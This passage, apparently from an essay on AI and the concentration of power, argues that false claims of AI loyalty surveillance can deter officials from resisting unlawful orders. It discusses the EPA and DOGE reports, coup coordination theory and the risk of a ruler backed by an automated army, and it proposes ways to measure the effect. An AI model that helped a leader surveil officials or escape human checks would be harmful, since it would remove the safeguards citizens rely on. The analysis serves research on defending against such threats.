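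### Why deployment data can miss a shift in power

In the scenario, the president gains control of the office without deploying any AI system, so an analyst who counted AI systems would see no change. The US government's April 2026 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, 1,818 of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. A false claim to have a system would add nothing to either total. If the president later bought a real one, the analyst would date the shift in power to the purchase, after officials had already stopped resisting.

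A ban on using AI to monitor loyalty would have the same gap, since a president with no such system could obey it and keep making the threat. Courts can more easily stop something that exists on paper. FedScoop's *Court blocks OPM ‘loyalty question’ from use in agency job applications* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal judge paused the use of a question on job applications that asked how applicants would advance the president's agenda. A spoken warning that passes from an appointee to a manager to an office leaves a court much less to examine.

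Lawmakers could close some of this gap by forbidding officials to threaten staff with political monitoring, whether or not the monitoring exists. They could also require agencies to tell employees in writing what software scans their messages and why. Employees could then check an appointee's claims against the written notice. The notice would help less where staff expect the agency to lie.

International monitoring has a related weakness. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that human rights bodies often wait for a visible violation before they apply pressure, while states can use AI to deter or incapacitate opponents before a violation is visible. They are writing about systems that states actually use, and a claim with no system behind it would be even harder for these bodies to detect.

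Progress in AI makes false claims of AI surveillance more believable. Reading every message in an agency for signs of disloyalty would once have taken a huge staff of analysts, so an official could reasonably have dismissed the threat. Language models can now do this cheaply. A federal employee in Nevada told CNN that they chose their terms carefully in work chats, in case someone was searching the messages with a language model. They were careful because they knew AI could do this, though they had no evidence that anyone was using it that way.

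Access to data also makes claims of surveillance more believable. In October 2026 a judge ruled that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). Employees who suspected in 2025 that DOGE had information it should not have were right. That gave them a reason to believe the next rumour, even though having personnel records is not the same as reading people's chats.

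The same progress may limit how long bluffing matters. As monitoring becomes cheaper, a leader who wants it can install it, and Nagawa's account of real surveillance then describes the danger better. False claims matter most in the months or years before that, when a leader may be able to replace the people who would have objected to installing it.

Claims about AI can influence rulers as well as their subordinates. Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* argues that speculation about artificial general intelligence helped inspire Musk's cuts to the civil service. If so, an exaggerated belief about AI helped weaken a check on the president by prompting the removal of officials, without any need to frighten them.

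### How long a bluff can last

People have often stopped believing coup plotters quickly. In July 1944, the German officers who tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. Some believed this for an afternoon, but even supporters began to desert after Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive. Orbach uses this case to argue that Singh underrates ideology, because German soldiers would not have followed the plotters while Hitler lived, whatever they thought other officers were doing.

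The Turkish coup plotters of 2016 declared victory on a major television station, as Singh's theory recommends. President Erdoğan responded by mobile phone on another channel, and crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, Singh says the plotters' statement lacked credibility because a newscaster read it and no general put his name to it. Orbach concludes more broadly that nobody can use one broadcast to control what a modern country hears. The EPA warning also reached the press quickly, and one employee dismissed the alleged spying as "kind of pathetic".

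This is a serious objection. A leader probably could not govern for years on an empty claim about AI, because officials would notice colleagues breaking the rules without being punished, as British drivers seem to have noticed how rarely police gave breath tests. In the scenario, five more people willing to resist would bring the total back to 60.

But a false claim about a secret system is harder to refute than a false claim that Hitler is dead. Goebbels only had to produce evidence that Hitler was alive, while the EPA's staff would need proof that no software anywhere was reading their messages, which the agency's denials did not provide.

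A short-lived bluff can also have lasting effects. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* models officers who want to join a coup only if others do. Once a regime has survived an early test, they may never rebel, however unhappy they become, because each expects the others not to. Similarly, if a bluff kept officials from resisting one unlawful order, they would still have seen that their colleagues did not resist, and might expect the same next time.

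### Force and lasting control

Three years of talk about smart cameras failed to keep Iranians at home in January 2026, and the government survived the uprising by shooting people. Anyone who explains control mainly through belief has to account for that.

Weapons also matter in coups. Capozza's *When Coups Win* treats coups as a coordination problem too, but one in which a person's influence depends on their arms, their command and how close they are to the centre of power. Adding people without these assets makes no difference in this model. By this reasoning, frightening 60 licensing officials gains a president little if the commander of the capital's garrison is not frightened.

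Davidson makes a related point about Ghana, where a military government became so unpopular that it eventually handed back power. In 2025 he cited Hungary as a democracy losing its checks and balances, and voters removed Orbán in April 2026. Both governments needed the cooperation of the wider society.

The American reports raise the same doubt on a smaller scale. By the time of the warning about AI, the EPA had put nearly 600 employees on leave and planned to cut 65 per cent of its budget. Staff therefore had good reason to keep their opinions to themselves even if they thought the AI did not exist.

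These objections show that belief cannot replace force, though it can reduce how much force a ruler needs. A president who can frighten 55 of 60 objectors has to dismiss only the other five. Force also depends on people deciding to use it, and Singh's evidence suggests that they decide partly by guessing what others will do. Davidson's account describes a greater danger than any bluff, because a ruler with a loyal automated army would not depend on those people or need to care what anyone believed.

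### The risk of seeing danger everywhere

Governments exaggerate constantly, and an analyst who treats every boast about AI as a step towards dictatorship will be wrong nearly every time. The theory that such claims give states power can also become impossible to refute, because an analyst can explain obedience by saying officials believed the bluff and resistance by saying they saw through it.

Warnings can also spread the fear they describe. Within a month of the Reuters report, EPIC (2025) opened an investigation into the alleged monitoring of federal workers. An investigation can uncover the truth, but until it does, its announcement gives nervous staff another reason to believe the rumour.

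A threat model, an account of who could cause a harm and by what steps, should therefore include very few of these claims. A claim belongs in one if it reaches people whose refusal could stop an abuse of power, they cannot check it, and it comes with a penalty they fear. The EPA warning may meet this standard, but a police chief's boast to shoplifters about new cameras does not, even if it is false.

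The model should also distinguish claims about AI use from confirmed use. An entry on the EPA could read, "Appointees told managers that AI was reading chats, and nobody has confirmed it."

### What observers could track

Observers would need to know when each claim was made, who heard it and when any real system began to operate. They could then compare offices that heard the claim with similar offices that did not.

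| What to track | Result that would support the thesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal objections, complaints to inspectors and requests for legal advice | They fall after the claim, before any system or wave of dismissals | They stay level, or fall only after dismissals |
| Anonymous surveys asking officials whether they would refuse an unlawful order, and how many colleagues they think would | Officials increasingly underestimate their colleagues after the claim | Their estimates do not change |
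| Contracts, software settings and search logs | No system was running when behaviour changed | A working system was already catching people |
| Behaviour after someone disproves the claim | Resistance stays below its old level | Resistance returns at once |

The survey would be the most useful of these, because the scenario depends on officials misjudging each other. It would also be the hardest to do, since people who fear monitoring may not trust a promise of anonymity. Complaints are easier to count, but a fall in their number is harder to interpret, because the most determined officials may have resigned or the government may have stopped giving objectionable orders. Researchers should therefore follow the same people over time and record what their superiors asked of them.

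In Budapest, a threat drew a larger crowd than ever. Evidence that threats commonly backfire like this among officials would count heavily against the thesis. Evidence that staff react the same way to warnings about human supervisors and warnings about AI would too. In that case, claims about monitoring would still matter, but accounts of AI and power would have no special reason to include them.

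The EPA could provide a first test. If the records PEER has requested showed that no software was being used to detect disloyalty in April 2025, researchers could check whether complaints and formal objections at the agency fell that month compared with those at agencies where nobody had warned of such software. They would have to allow for the budget cuts and the 600 employees on leave.
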